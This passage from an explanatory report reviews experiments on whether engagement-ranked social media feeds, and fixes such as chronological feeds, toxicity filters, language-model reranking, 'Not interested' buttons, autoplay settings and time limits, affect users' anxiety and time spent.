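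Stone's objection is reasonable because there is no placebo for quitting Facebook. Someone who has read that it is bad for them may report feeling better after a week away because they expected to. Allcott's team reduced this problem by having both groups leave for at least a week, but couldn't eliminate it because one group knew it would stay away much longer. A company with this worry would normally run a better-controlled study, but the school districts say Meta stopped its research. Meta's researchers did help run the published trial that same autumn, under an agreement that gave the company no power to block the results.

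The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The sentence quoted from Meta's documents doesn't include the size of the drop in anxiety, so the drop could have been as small as the one in the published trial. Because everyone in the published trial had a week off, any relief that began in that week and lasted would have appeared in both groups and cancelled out in the comparison between them.

### Switching off the ranking

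Quitting a platform removes everything on it, so changing only the ranking would be a better test of the doom spiral. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* by moving some Facebook and Instagram users to reverse-chronological feeds during the same election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content.

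Guess and colleagues designed the experiment to study politics, and found no detectable change in polarisation or political attitudes. They don't mention mood in their published summary. Even if they had measured anxiety, they would have struggled to tell whether a change came from seeing different posts or spending less time on the app.

In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 people to the ranked or the chronological feed, and at the end asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People who were switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one were 0.03 SD less satisfied than those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who were switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one were 0.01 SD less satisfied than those who stayed on the ranked feed. Neither difference was statistically significant.

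The first result is too imprecise to rule out that the ranked feed lowered satisfaction by as much as 0.1 SD, which would be a bigger effect than using Facebook at all had in the deactivation trial. The second is more precise and suggests that switching the ranking off improved satisfaction by no more than about 0.03 SD. But satisfaction with life is a broad judgement, and someone could worry about a war every night for seven weeks and still give the same answer.

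A direct test of the doom spiral, which would switch a ranked feed on or off at random and measure people's anxiety over the following weeks, is still missing. Milli's study measured anxiety only tweet by tweet, and the universities' accounts of the Bluesky experiment give no results for anxiety.

### Why switching off may not undo the effect

In the X experiment, people who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative policy priorities (by 0.11 SD) and became more sympathetic to the Kremlin's view of the war in Ukraine (by 0.12 SD). People who switched away from it didn't move back.

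Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people kept following the accounts they had found through the ranked feed. By the end, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. The two groups may also have differed to begin with. Those who had already chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The researchers adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but people who choose their own settings might also differ in ways nobody measured.

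The same thing could happen with alarming news. Suppose the ranking kept showing the woman with the phone three accounts that post war footage, so she followed them. If she switches to a chronological feed, she will still get their clips, and possibly more of them if they post often. An experiment that only switched the ranking off might find no improvement in her mood even if the ranking had caused the problem. Researchers would learn more by also switching it on for people who had never used it.

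### Giving people more news

Researchers can also add news to a feed and see whether people feel worse. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and turn on notifications. A randomly chosen group followed news organisations, and the rest followed accounts about subjects like cooking, cinema or art. The news group learned slightly more about current events, became better at telling true stories from false ones and trusted the news more.

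The researchers didn't measure mood, although the wars in Ukraine and Gaza were both in the news at the time. About half of the news group said they were unlikely to unfollow the accounts, and 13 per cent had already unfollowed them. That suggests most people found the extra news tolerable, but doomscrollers would also keep following the accounts.

Altay and colleagues hope their approach could start a loop in which the software recommends more news to people who engage with it. This is the same ranking step as in the doom spiral, but they describe it as a benefit. Whether it is one probably depends on what kind of news the software recommends next and how the reader responds.

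Experiments in the United States and Poland measured well-being, including anxiety and anger. Americans who agreed to avoid the news for a week felt no better than a comparison group, and Poles who agreed to follow more news for two weeks felt no worse. But neither group changed its habits much. The Poles visited news sites about 5.5 times a day, compared with 4.6 times in their comparison group. About one extra visit a day is a weak test of how watching war clips for an evening affects someone.

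### What leaving a platform can't separate

Someone who quits Facebook stops seeing alarming news there, but also stops seeing other people's holidays, arguments between strangers and messages from friends. The effects of losing these may partly cancel out. Suppose alarming posts raise a user's anxiety by 0.10 SD, while contact with friends lowers it by 0.07 SD. Leaving would remove both and reduce anxiety by only 0.03 SD, about as much as in the trial, even though the alarming posts had raised it by more than three times that amount.

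The time people got back probably explains little of the improvement. In Allcott's trial, people who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day but spent about three-quarters of that time on other apps, so their total time on phone apps fell by only nine minutes. People who left Instagram replaced all of the time with other apps. Both groups spent more time on apps such as TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommender systems. If those feeds also make people anxious, swapping one for another would bring little relief, and the trial would underestimate the harm feeds do in general.

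Comparison with other people may matter more than news, at least on Instagram. The improvement there was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.11 SD, which fits the common concern that Instagram makes young women compare themselves with others. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over benefited more than younger users. The researchers hadn't planned either analysis in advance, so both results need repeating.

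Election news doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Only about 6 per cent of what people saw on Facebook in 2020 concerned politics, and politically active users didn't benefit significantly more from leaving. But 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, and news about a virus can frighten people who have no interest in politics.

### When only one feed changes

All these trials changed what a limited number of people saw and left everyone else's feeds unchanged, so they can't test the supply step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a platform that had never ranked posts, 10 in every 100 would be alarming. Ranking rewards alarming posts, so people write more of them, and even a chronological feed now contains 15. The woman's ranked feed contains 18. If she switches to the chronological feed, a researcher will record a drop of three alarming posts, although ranking added eight.

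*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulates what might happen if many people switched to a chronological feed at once, using data on how Italian Twitter users reposted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. When every simulated user had a chronological feed, people spread their attention over more accounts and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more, while reposts fell modestly. The model doesn't include mood. It also takes the number of posts by politicians and news outlets from the real data, so it can't predict whether they would post fewer alarming stories if ranking stopped rewarding such stories.

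Facebook opened to one American college after another in 2004 and 2005. Allcott and colleagues describe research by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin that used the staggered dates to estimate the site's effect on students' mental health. It worsened by 0.085 SD, about 40 per cent more than the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020. The larger figure might reflect the difference between one person leaving and a whole community joining, or between students and adults of all ages. But Facebook had no news feed at the time, so a ranked feed of alarming posts can't have been the cause.

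## Can ranking be changed so that alarm is not rewarded?

Companies can change a ranking to favour angry and hostile posts less, and some of these changes reduce engagement only slightly. It is much less clear that the changes make people calmer. Most trials have tried to reduce toxic or divisive posts rather than frightening news, and the largest trial found no effect on well-being.

A company can stop rewarding alarm by changing what raises or lowers a post's score. It doesn't have to return to a chronological feed.

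### Ranking by what people say they want

A feed could rank posts by people's stated preferences instead of their behaviour. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed with the tweets from their 2023 audit of Twitter. The researchers gave a tweet one point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, zero if they were indifferent and minus one if they didn't want to, then built each person a new feed from their ten highest-scoring tweets.

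Tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in Twitter's own ranking, and readers' feelings differed in the same way. None of the later field trials provides such direct evidence about anxiety. But nobody scrolled through the new feed. Participants had also described their feelings about each tweet in the same survey, so someone who had just called a tweet upsetting may have been more likely to reject it.

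The new feed was less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own party than Twitter's ranking did, and about as much towards the opposing one. In a war, a feed built this way might drop reports that reflect badly on the reader's own country and keep those about the enemy's crimes.

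A small change in how the researchers broke ties avoided much of this problem. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers had been ordering tied tweets at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility to the other party, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

These results come from choosing ten tweets out of about 20, roughly half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had picked. A real platform chooses from a far larger pool, so it might find polite posts from the other side that people would welcome, or enough agreeable posts to exclude the other side completely.

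### Limiting the most active accounts

A small group of users writes much of the most hostile material, so a feed could limit how much space their posts take up. William Brady's team did this with "diversified extremity", the third feed in their Bluesky experiment. The paper's supplement, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), describes how it worked. Anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours, which only about 1 per cent of users did, became less likely to appear near the top, and the count reset each day. The feed also lowered posts that a classifier rated as toxic and raised those it rated as constructive.

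People with this feed saw less toxic content and less outrage than people with the engagement-ranked feed, according to Northwestern University. They were also more accurate in judging how appropriate other users considered toxic posts. After the election, they said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people would use such a feed as much as an engagement-ranked one, because the researchers required everyone to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. The weekly surveys covered enjoyment and politics but not anxiety. Because the feed changed several things at once, the results don't show how much the limit on frequent posters contributed.

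### Hiding toxic posts

An experiment in the summer of 2022 gives a better idea of what a platform might lose. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues asked 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them. The extension hid anything that software predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, as one of the researchers explains in ProMarket.

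People in that group spent about 9 per cent less time on Facebook each day, and they saw and clicked on fewer adverts. A combined measure of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with the largest drop on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube. Some of the lost time went to other social media sites, such as Reddit. If only one company cleans up its feed, it may therefore lose users' time to competitors.

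Lower engagement doesn't necessarily mean people were worse off. In a separate experiment with 4,120 participants, the same team found that people were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments under more toxic posts. The researchers also asked participants how much money they would want to read similar posts in future. The answers were mixed, but by this measure some toxic posts made people worse off, even though toxicity attracted more clicks.

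Because the extension hid toxic posts, people had fewer chances to react to them. A feed that closely followed each person's reactions should gradually have offered fewer, but the platforms kept selecting as many toxic posts for these people as before. This suggests that a person's reactions had only a weak effect on how many toxic posts the ranking selected, although people presumably still saw and reacted to such posts on their phones, where the extension couldn't hide them.

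People who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic. If a platform made the same change for everyone, there would be fewer toxic posts to rank, so the total effect could be larger than the experiment measured. Reading frightening posts may not lead people to write them in the same way, since a rude tone is easier to pick up than a piece of news.

### Reordering posts with a language model

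Simple classifiers are good at spotting insults but poor at judging what a post means. Language models can apply a more complicated description, so they can be used to rank a narrower kind of post lower. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on X with 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. The extension moved posts with at least four of these features far down the feed for one group and added more such posts for another.

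Such posts normally made up about 11 per cent of what participants saw. Moving them down cut exposure by 91 per cent over the following week. In short surveys in the feed, participants then rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding more such posts raised anger and sadness by similar amounts.

These changes in mood seem to have been brief. The survey appeared where one of the hostile posts would have been, so it mostly compared people who had just read such a post with people who hadn't. When the researchers asked about emotions again after the experiment, they found no significant difference. They didn't ask about anxiety, but they did ask how calm people felt, which didn't change in either group.

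Likes, reposts and time spent on X didn't change significantly, although a larger study might have found small differences. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people in the United States to see either their normal Facebook, X and Reddit feeds or one of five altered versions, and collected data for six months around the 2024 election. The table shows how each version changed people's experience of the platforms and the time they spent there. The experience score covers whether people had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content they considered bad for the world.

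| Change to the feed | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved constructive posts up | −0.025 (not significant) | −0.30 (not significant) | +0.15 (not significant) |
| Moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down | −0.016 (not significant) | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
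| Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.010 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.51 |
| Added news from reliable outlets | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 (not significant) |

Participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the browser and three on X. The clear drops on Facebook were therefore about 7 or 8 per cent, close to the 9 per cent in the toxicity experiment. But on X, moving toxic posts down increased the time people spent by about 16 per cent. A calmer feed may therefore lose users' attention on one platform without doing so on another.

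None of the five versions improved well-being, which was measured by a questionnaire asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life over the past two weeks. On average, the altered feeds changed the score by −0.003 standard deviations, and the estimate is precise enough to make an improvement of more than about 0.03 standard deviations unlikely. The altered feeds also had no significant effect on answers to a question in the feed about feeling "angry, sad, or disgusted", though few people answered it.

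The version that challenged stereotypes came closest to filtering out alarm. It replaced the most political fifth of each feed, and a language model screened the replacements to limit very pessimistic or "doom-oriented" posts. Well-being didn't detectably change, and people reported slightly worse experiences. But this was a poor test of removing doom, because the other four-fifths of the feed could be as gloomy as before, and people may have disliked reading posts that contradicted their beliefs.

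The extension also worked only on computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so participants could still spend much more time with the usual feed than with the gentler one. The trial is good evidence that small changes to a small part of people's viewing don't improve their mood, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from changing everything they see.

Piccardi's team could use the same method to test alarm more directly. Martin Saveski, a member of the team, told Scientific American that the approach could also be applied to well-being and mental health.

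### Feeds that respond to distress

The changes described so far treat a calm user and a frightened one alike. A feed could instead protect people only when they seem to be in trouble. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose such a system for people at risk of suicide. It takes the scores from an ordinary recommender and adjusts them:

new score = p − α × v × ρ + β × v × τ

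Here p is the user's predicted interest in an item, and v is how vulnerable the user is, from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis). The item has risk ρ and potential to comfort τ, both also from 0 to 1. The operator chooses α and β to set how strongly the system responds to each. If the new score would be negative, the system sets it to zero.

Suppose the woman with the phone has a predicted interest of 0.6 in a war clip with a risk of 0.8 and a comfort value of 0.1. Her interest in a video about building a greenhouse is 0.5, with a risk of 0.05 and a comfort value of 0.7. With α and β both at 0.2, the scores change like this:

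| Her estimated vulnerability | War clip | Greenhouse video |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Her feed changes only on bad days, when it shows the greenhouse first even though her behaviour suggests she would rather watch the war.

The researchers tested the formula on an archive of a million film ratings. A language model, told to act as a clinical psychologist, rated each film's risk and its potential to comfort. For example, it labelled the thriller *Copycat* harmful and *Toy Story* therapeutic. As the researchers raised the simulated users' vulnerability from 0 to 0.56, harmful films fell from 9.2 per cent of the top ten recommendations to none. When vulnerability reached its maximum of 1, the share of therapeutic films had risen from 53 to 97 per cent.

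The recommendations also matched people's tastes less well. A standard accuracy score, which is higher when films a person rated highly appear near the top, fell by about a third, from 0.220 to 0.150. The researchers consider this an acceptable loss of accuracy in exchange for safety in a crisis, which seems reasonable if the crisis is real.

But the simulation shows only that the formula works as designed. The same language model supplied both the ratings used to move films down and the labels used to count the harmful ones that remained, so a large drop in that count was almost inevitable. The researchers have not tried the system on people. Someone in despair might find a feed full of cheerful comedies insulting, or leave it for an app that shows what they were looking for.

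The formula also needs a value for v, which the researchers assume other software will provide, perhaps by analysing what people write. The platform would therefore have to infer its users' mental health. Suppose 20 users in every 1,000 are in crisis, and the software classifies 90 per cent of people correctly, whether they are in crisis or not. It would find 18 of the 20 but also flag 98 people who were not in crisis, so fewer than one in six of the people it flagged would be in crisis.

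*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers mood from how people use an app. The paper tests it only on simulated users and videos. The system labels people who scroll a lot but watch little as "stressed", and people who watch steadily and interact a lot as "happy". It starts a recovery mode when a bad mood seems to have lasted three days. These guesses could easily be wrong, because a woman who spent every evening watching and interacting with war clips could be labelled happy, and the recovery mode would never start.

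### What platforms already do

Large platforms already use some signals besides engagement. X, for example, penalizes posts that a viewer seems likely to report. Stray and colleagues note that X also chooses its Community Notes, user-written corrections to misleading posts, based partly on whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of them. Meta has used a similar signal to rank comments.

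People's stated preferences still have little influence on ranking because platforms seldom learn what they are. Milli and colleagues explain that survey answers and taps on buttons such as "do not recommend" are rare, so engagement remains the main target. Piccardi's participants saw an average of 158 posts a day. If a platform asked such a person one question a week, it would record their viewing time on about 1,100 posts for each answer. Platforms could work around this by learning from passive behaviour only where it helps predict what people say they value. They could also consider whether people choose to come back later, instead of how long they stay.

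Platforms also tend to penalize unpleasant material separately, after the main ranking, according to Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues. This is easier than rebuilding the ranking, but the underlying model can keep learning that the woman responds to war clips and scoring them highly. A fixed penalty may then become too small, as happened with Facebook's highest-scoring posts. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues also cite a finding by Chee and colleagues that fixed penalties can increase harm in the long run if users' preferences change.

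Outsiders have confirmed only part of what companies say about these measures. X's code shows that a penalty exists but not how much it changes a typical feed. The evidence that Facebook's change to angry reactions reduced disturbing content comes from the company's own staff. Amnesty International ran three accounts by hand in France and found no sign of TikTok's limits on gloomy posts. This shows that the limits can fail, though three accounts are too few to show that they don't exist.

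Companies have a financial reason to be cautious about going further. Gauthier and colleagues found that moving people from X's chronological feed to its ranked one increased their engagement. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which other ways of ranking had those benefits. Jason Burton and his fellow researchers suggest that regulation may be necessary if platforms see such rankings as a threat to their business.

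### Would people miss news they need?

People need to see some alarming posts. If a feed demoted a report of contaminated water to avoid upsetting anyone, people could get sick. This is a good argument against penalising all frightening posts, but a weaker one against the changes researchers have tested. Engagement ranking also already pushes news organisations' posts down on X, so it isn't a neutral starting point.

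Software can separate some useful warnings from hostility. The supplement to the Bluesky study gives examples of posts that the classifier rated as constructive and the third feed would have moved up. One called it "legit terrifying" that people might cook chicken to only 102°F, and gave the safe temperature. Another warned that the shock of cold river water could drown even a strong swimmer. In the toxicity experiment, hiding rude posts barely changed the share of posts on politics and 25 other subjects.

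Other rules could do more damage. A fire service that posted evacuation updates every hour would exceed Bluesky's limit of five posts within six hours. The doom model screened for posts with "a negative or pessimistic outlook", which might well include an accurate report of a radiation leak. A platform could exempt emergency services and reputable news outlets from these rules, but it would then have to decide which outlets are reputable.

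Lowering a post in the feed instead of deleting it is a partial answer. Chenyan Jia, who worked on Piccardi's experiment, told Northeastern University that the team "didn't remove anything" because of concerns about censorship. People could still reach the posts by scrolling far enough, but they saw 91 per cent fewer of them, so for most readers lowering a post would differ little from hiding it.

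Stray's trial tested people's knowledge by asking them to pick out false headlines from a list of recent political news. On average, the altered feeds had no detectable effect on scores. Scores fell by 0.15 SD among people who weren't Democrats, with no clear change among Democrats. The drop could be due to chance, because the researchers compared several groups on many outcomes, but it is a reason to check whether a calmer feed leaves some people less well informed. Adding news to the feed didn't detectably improve knowledge either, and it made people's experience slightly worse.

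Limiting repetition would probably hide less of the information people need than penalising alarming posts would. The woman learns from the first clip that a missile has hit an apartment block, and she might learn from a second which roads are closed. She is unlikely to learn anything useful from the twelfth clip of the same building. A feed could show her the first report as prominently as it does now, then require later ones to contain something new. Recognising what is new would be difficult, because a clip that looks like all the others might be the one that shows the fire spreading to her street.

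## Do labels, controls and stopping points help users?

Some labels, controls and stopping points change what people see or how long they watch, but there is little evidence that they reduce anxiety. All of them leave the ranking model in place. A label describes an item before people open it, a control lets them state what they want, and a stopping point gives them a chance to leave.

### Labels and warning screens

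Kelly and Sharot, who found a weak loop between mood and web browsing, also tested whether labels could interrupt it. They showed 109 people three pages of Google results in turn. Each page had three real results for the same query, one worded very positively, one neutrally and one very negatively. Participants picked a result and read it for 90 seconds. For 55 of them, a small scale beside each result ran from "feel better" to "feel worse", with an arrow showing where that result fell. The other 54 saw no labels.

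People who saw the labels chose fewer negative pages (p = 0.043, so a difference this large would occur about one time in 23 if labels had no effect). The published coefficient appears to mean one fewer negative page in every nine choices. People who saw labels also chose more positive pages, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Ordinary search results probably differ less in tone than those in the study, so labels might affect people's choices less in ordinary searches.

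In a follow-up, 200 people made six choices each, all with labels. They picked positive pages 48 per cent of the time and negative ones 24 per cent, and reported a better mood after the more positive pages. Kelly and Sharot say the labels improved mood, but the study can't show that because it had no unlabelled group. The positive pages might have improved mood just as much without labels, and a label that predicts a better mood may itself influence the mood people report.

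Kelly and Sharot advise against labelling pages by tone alone, because an answer that may upset the reader, such as that smoking causes cancer, could also save their life. They propose also rating each page on whether it helps people act and whether it adds to their understanding, and they have built a browser plug-in that shows all three scores. A list of air-raid shelters that are open might score badly for tone but very well for usefulness.

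A search page lets people compare results before they click, but a video feed often starts the next clip automatically, so a label there would have to work more like a warning screen, which covers a post until the user chooses to see it. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), Milton, Runningen and colleagues held design workshops with 21 people with diagnosed or self-diagnosed anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. One participant wanted platforms to blur triggering posts automatically, and another wanted a notice on posts that several people had flagged.

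The workshops collected these ideas but didn't test them. A warning screen could spare people a shock, but it could also make them curious. If the software counts a tap on the warning as interest, a frightened user who looks anyway may give it a clearer signal than someone who just lets the clip play.

### "Not interested" buttons

YouTube's "Not interested" button worked well in a test with artificial accounts and badly in a test with real people. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) set up 140 artificial accounts in August 2022 for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They had each account watch 40 videos on one subject, such as right-wing politics or opposition to religion, after which that subject made up 20 to 37 per cent of the homepage on average. They then used each account to test one method of removing the subject, repeating it 40 times.

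The second test is Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), in which 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random, and the researchers checked whether YouTube still recommended similar videos.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American YouTube users. This table combines the results, with the last column covering people who knew of a control and had received unwanted recommendations:

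| Control | Fall in the subject's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Knew of it | Had used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 88% | 11% | 56% | 83% |
| Remove from history | 77% | 29% | 51% | 54% |
| Don't recommend channel | 49% | 43% | 35% | 81% |
| Dislike | 30–45% | 12% | 94% | 38% |

Persistence may explain much of the difference between the artificial accounts' and the volunteers' results with "Not interested". The artificial accounts kept trying to remove one subject and watched nothing else, while a volunteer might have rejected one video and then watched others like it.

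The two tests also measured different things. Mozilla looked for videos similar to the one a person had rejected. Near-copies often come from the same channel, so blocking that channel should remove many of them. Liu and colleagues looked for any video on the same subject, and after their accounts blocked channels, nearly all the remaining videos came from channels they hadn't blocked. War news comes from hundreds of channels, so blocking one would probably remove little of it.

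One of Mozilla's examples involves videos similar to alarming news. A volunteer removed from their YouTube history a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough and what happened to her bones. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending medical horror stories, including one that began "A Man Was Licked By His Dog".

None of the controls in Liu's test significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. Someone might therefore clear war clips from the homepage, then open one report and find similar clips next to it.

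In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied a TikTok account that had been used to watch cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching it, 16 per cent for copies that skipped it and 4.75 per cent for copies that pressed "Not interested". The last group watched each cooking video before pressing the button, so the button seems to have outweighed the viewing time. This is encouraging for people who can't look away from a clip but don't want more like it.

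When the researchers repeated the test with cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in 10 of 15 runs. They then had some accounts start watching the subject again. The subject came back in 11 of the 15 runs where the account had skipped it, and in five of the 15 where the account had used the button. A feed should respond when people change their minds, but one evening of watching alarming news could likewise undo a doomscroller's efforts to avoid it.

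Almost all of Milton's participants said that such buttons did nothing. One described blocking an account "like seven times" and still seeing its posts. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a button can have an effect and still disappoint people. If 4.75 per cent of videos are still on the unwanted subject, someone who watches 200 will see nine or ten of them, compared with 61 before, and might reasonably conclude that the button is broken. TikTok also puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, where many people may never find it.

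A button that rejects a subject also doesn't let users choose when they see it. In interviews for *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024), one person was happy to watch horror during the day but hated getting it at night. The woman with the phone may likewise want war news at breakfast but not at eleven at night.

### Resets, sliders and custom feeds

A reset clears what the software has learned about a user. The closest thing to a test of one comes from Liu's accounts that watched 40 videos and then made 40 deletions from their history. Left-wing political videos fell from 30 per cent of their homepage to zero, and right-wing ones from 24 to 4 per cent. Antitheist videos fell only from 32 to 24 per cent, which could have been chance.

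Some of Milton's participants wanted to reset their feeds after getting stuck in a rabbit hole but couldn't find a way to do it. Kaplan and colleagues list refreshing the feed among TikTok's existing controls, so part of the problem may be that people don't know the option exists. A reset can also undo users' earlier filtering. Some participants said their feeds had lost all personalisation without warning, and they had to filter out distressing posts again.

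Several participants wanted sliders, for example to set how far recommendations could stray from their usual interests. The workshops didn't test these either, but *PILOT* (2025) gives some idea of what makes detailed controls usable. It let people shape a feed in a working system on Bluesky, using quick reactions, explicit rules or plain-language instructions. Participants chose different tools for different tasks, and the more powerful tools didn't always take more effort. People had trouble when they couldn't see what the system had recorded about their preferences or check that a change had worked.

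*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that Bluesky users can also choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. Some people clearly want them, but these figures don't show what share of people ever leave the standard feed. A custom feed isn't necessarily calmer either, since an anxious person could subscribe to one that shows only war news.

### Autoplay and endless scrolling

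Switching off autoplay reduces viewing, at least on Netflix. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 regular viewers in the United States to keep autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days, then checked their viewing records. Those who turned it off watched 21 fewer minutes a day, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. They took about 24 seconds longer between programmes, which suggests that even a brief pause to decide gives people a chance to stop.

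The experiment didn't measure mood, and an episode of a drama lasts much longer than a clip in a feed. A video app that asked for a decision after every clip might only annoy people. Participants disagreed about whether turning autoplay off was worth the inconvenience. Netflix offered the setting only on its website, although 92 per cent of participants usually watched on a smart TV.

There is less evidence about infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts so the page never ends. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Lee and colleagues in which disabling infinite scroll and similar features reduced distraction by 21 per cent. It also cites a study in which people had to interact with each post before they could scroll to the next. Participants paid more attention to individual posts but found the repetition frustrating. Paying more attention to each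 post is unlikely to help a doomscroller, and the extra interactions could provide more data for ranking posts.

### Reminders, limits and pauses

Meinhardt and colleagues tested three ways of interrupting people who had been scrolling through TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube Shorts for 15 minutes. For a week, an app on 104 people's phones picked one at random each time: a pop-up suggesting a break, dots that gradually covered the screen, or vibrations that grew stronger. The typical user stopped 7 seconds after the pop-up appeared, compared with 28 seconds for the vibrations and 56 for the dots.

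People who ignored the pop-up for more than about a minute before stopping rated it noticeably worse, while ratings of the dots stayed steady for more than two and a half minutes. About one person in eight was scrolling again within five minutes of stopping for the pop-up, though the typical break lasted about four hours. The study had no comparison group without interruptions, and some people would have stopped after 15 minutes anyway, so these times don't show how much scrolling the reminders prevented.

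An earlier week-long study of 72 people, *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), used a reminder modelled on those of TikTok and Instagram. Meinhardt and colleagues report that people in a low mood at home stopped sooner, and that sleepy people were more willing to accept the reminder but less likely to act on it.

The app One Sec interrupts users before they have seen anything. When they open a chosen app, it shows a breathing exercise for a few seconds, then asks whether they want to continue. RESET's *Good for Both the Climate and Well-Being* reports that people in one study opened their chosen apps 57 per cent less often after six weeks. The app's developers helped to run that study. People who open an app less often may also stay longer each time. A pause might do little for the woman with the phone, because she had a good reason to open the app.

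Time limits are the clearest case of people spending less time without clearly feeling better. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026), Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues randomly gave half of 70 iPhone users an app called Wellspent. Users set their own limits, and a full-screen reminder then suggested another activity, such as going for a walk, but let them carry on. Wellspent users spent about 29 minutes less a day on the app they considered most problematic, but their scores for problematic social media use did not fall significantly.

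*Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* (Brockmeier, Mertens and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the same trial, found no significant effect on well-being, negative feelings or stress. Stress fell by about half a point on a five-point scale among people with the app and by less than a fifth of a point in the other group, but only 50 people were left by then, so the difference could have been chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect medium-sized effects, so it would almost certainly have missed one as small as the benefit of leaving Facebook for six weeks. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Wellspent.

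The trial didn't measure anxiety specifically or record what people stopped watching. A user who cuts her evening viewing from an hour to half an hour might give up cooking videos and keep watching war clips.

### Who has to do the work?

A common objection to these tools is that they make users responsible for a problem the platform created, and that the people who most need to stop are the least able to use them. Accounts from Milton's participants support this. Some said it was exhausting "jumping through hoops" to get rid of posts that were already upsetting them. They also distrusted help from companies that profit from their attention. One found break reminders "very patronizing because it was from the platform", although another found similar messages from video creators helpful.

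The survey figures support the objection too. Fewer than half of people with unwanted recommendations have ever pressed YouTube's "Not interested" button, if they are as likely as anyone else to know about it. Liu's accounts got their results with 40 attempts. Laws that require platforms to offer such controls may achieve little if people can't find them.

People who struggle to stop sometimes benefit most from help. In Meinhardt's study, the pop-up worked best for people with low self-control, perhaps because others could stop without it. In the Wellspent trial, stress fell more among people who had reported more problematic phone use at the start. Milton's participants asked for more control, including break reminders that they could switch on and write themselves.

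The objection is therefore stronger against tools that people have to find and keep using than against ones that work by default. The Netflix viewers had to change a setting only once. A platform such as Netflix could turn autoplay off by default, which would help users who never open the settings menu. Defaults can still be wrong for some people. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a workplace study in which software that blocked distractions helped people with low self-control focus but made those with high self-control more stressed.

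## What do laws and courts require of feed design?

Most of the main rules on feeds in the European Union and the United States try to reduce compulsive use, usually by minors, by limiting how long people scroll or what a feed can learn from their behaviour. None of the main rules specifically limits alarming news. A European case against TikTok, announced in November 2026, comes closest to addressing the doom spiral, because it concerns the effects of repeatedly recommending distressing videos to someone who watches them.

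### The Digital Services Act

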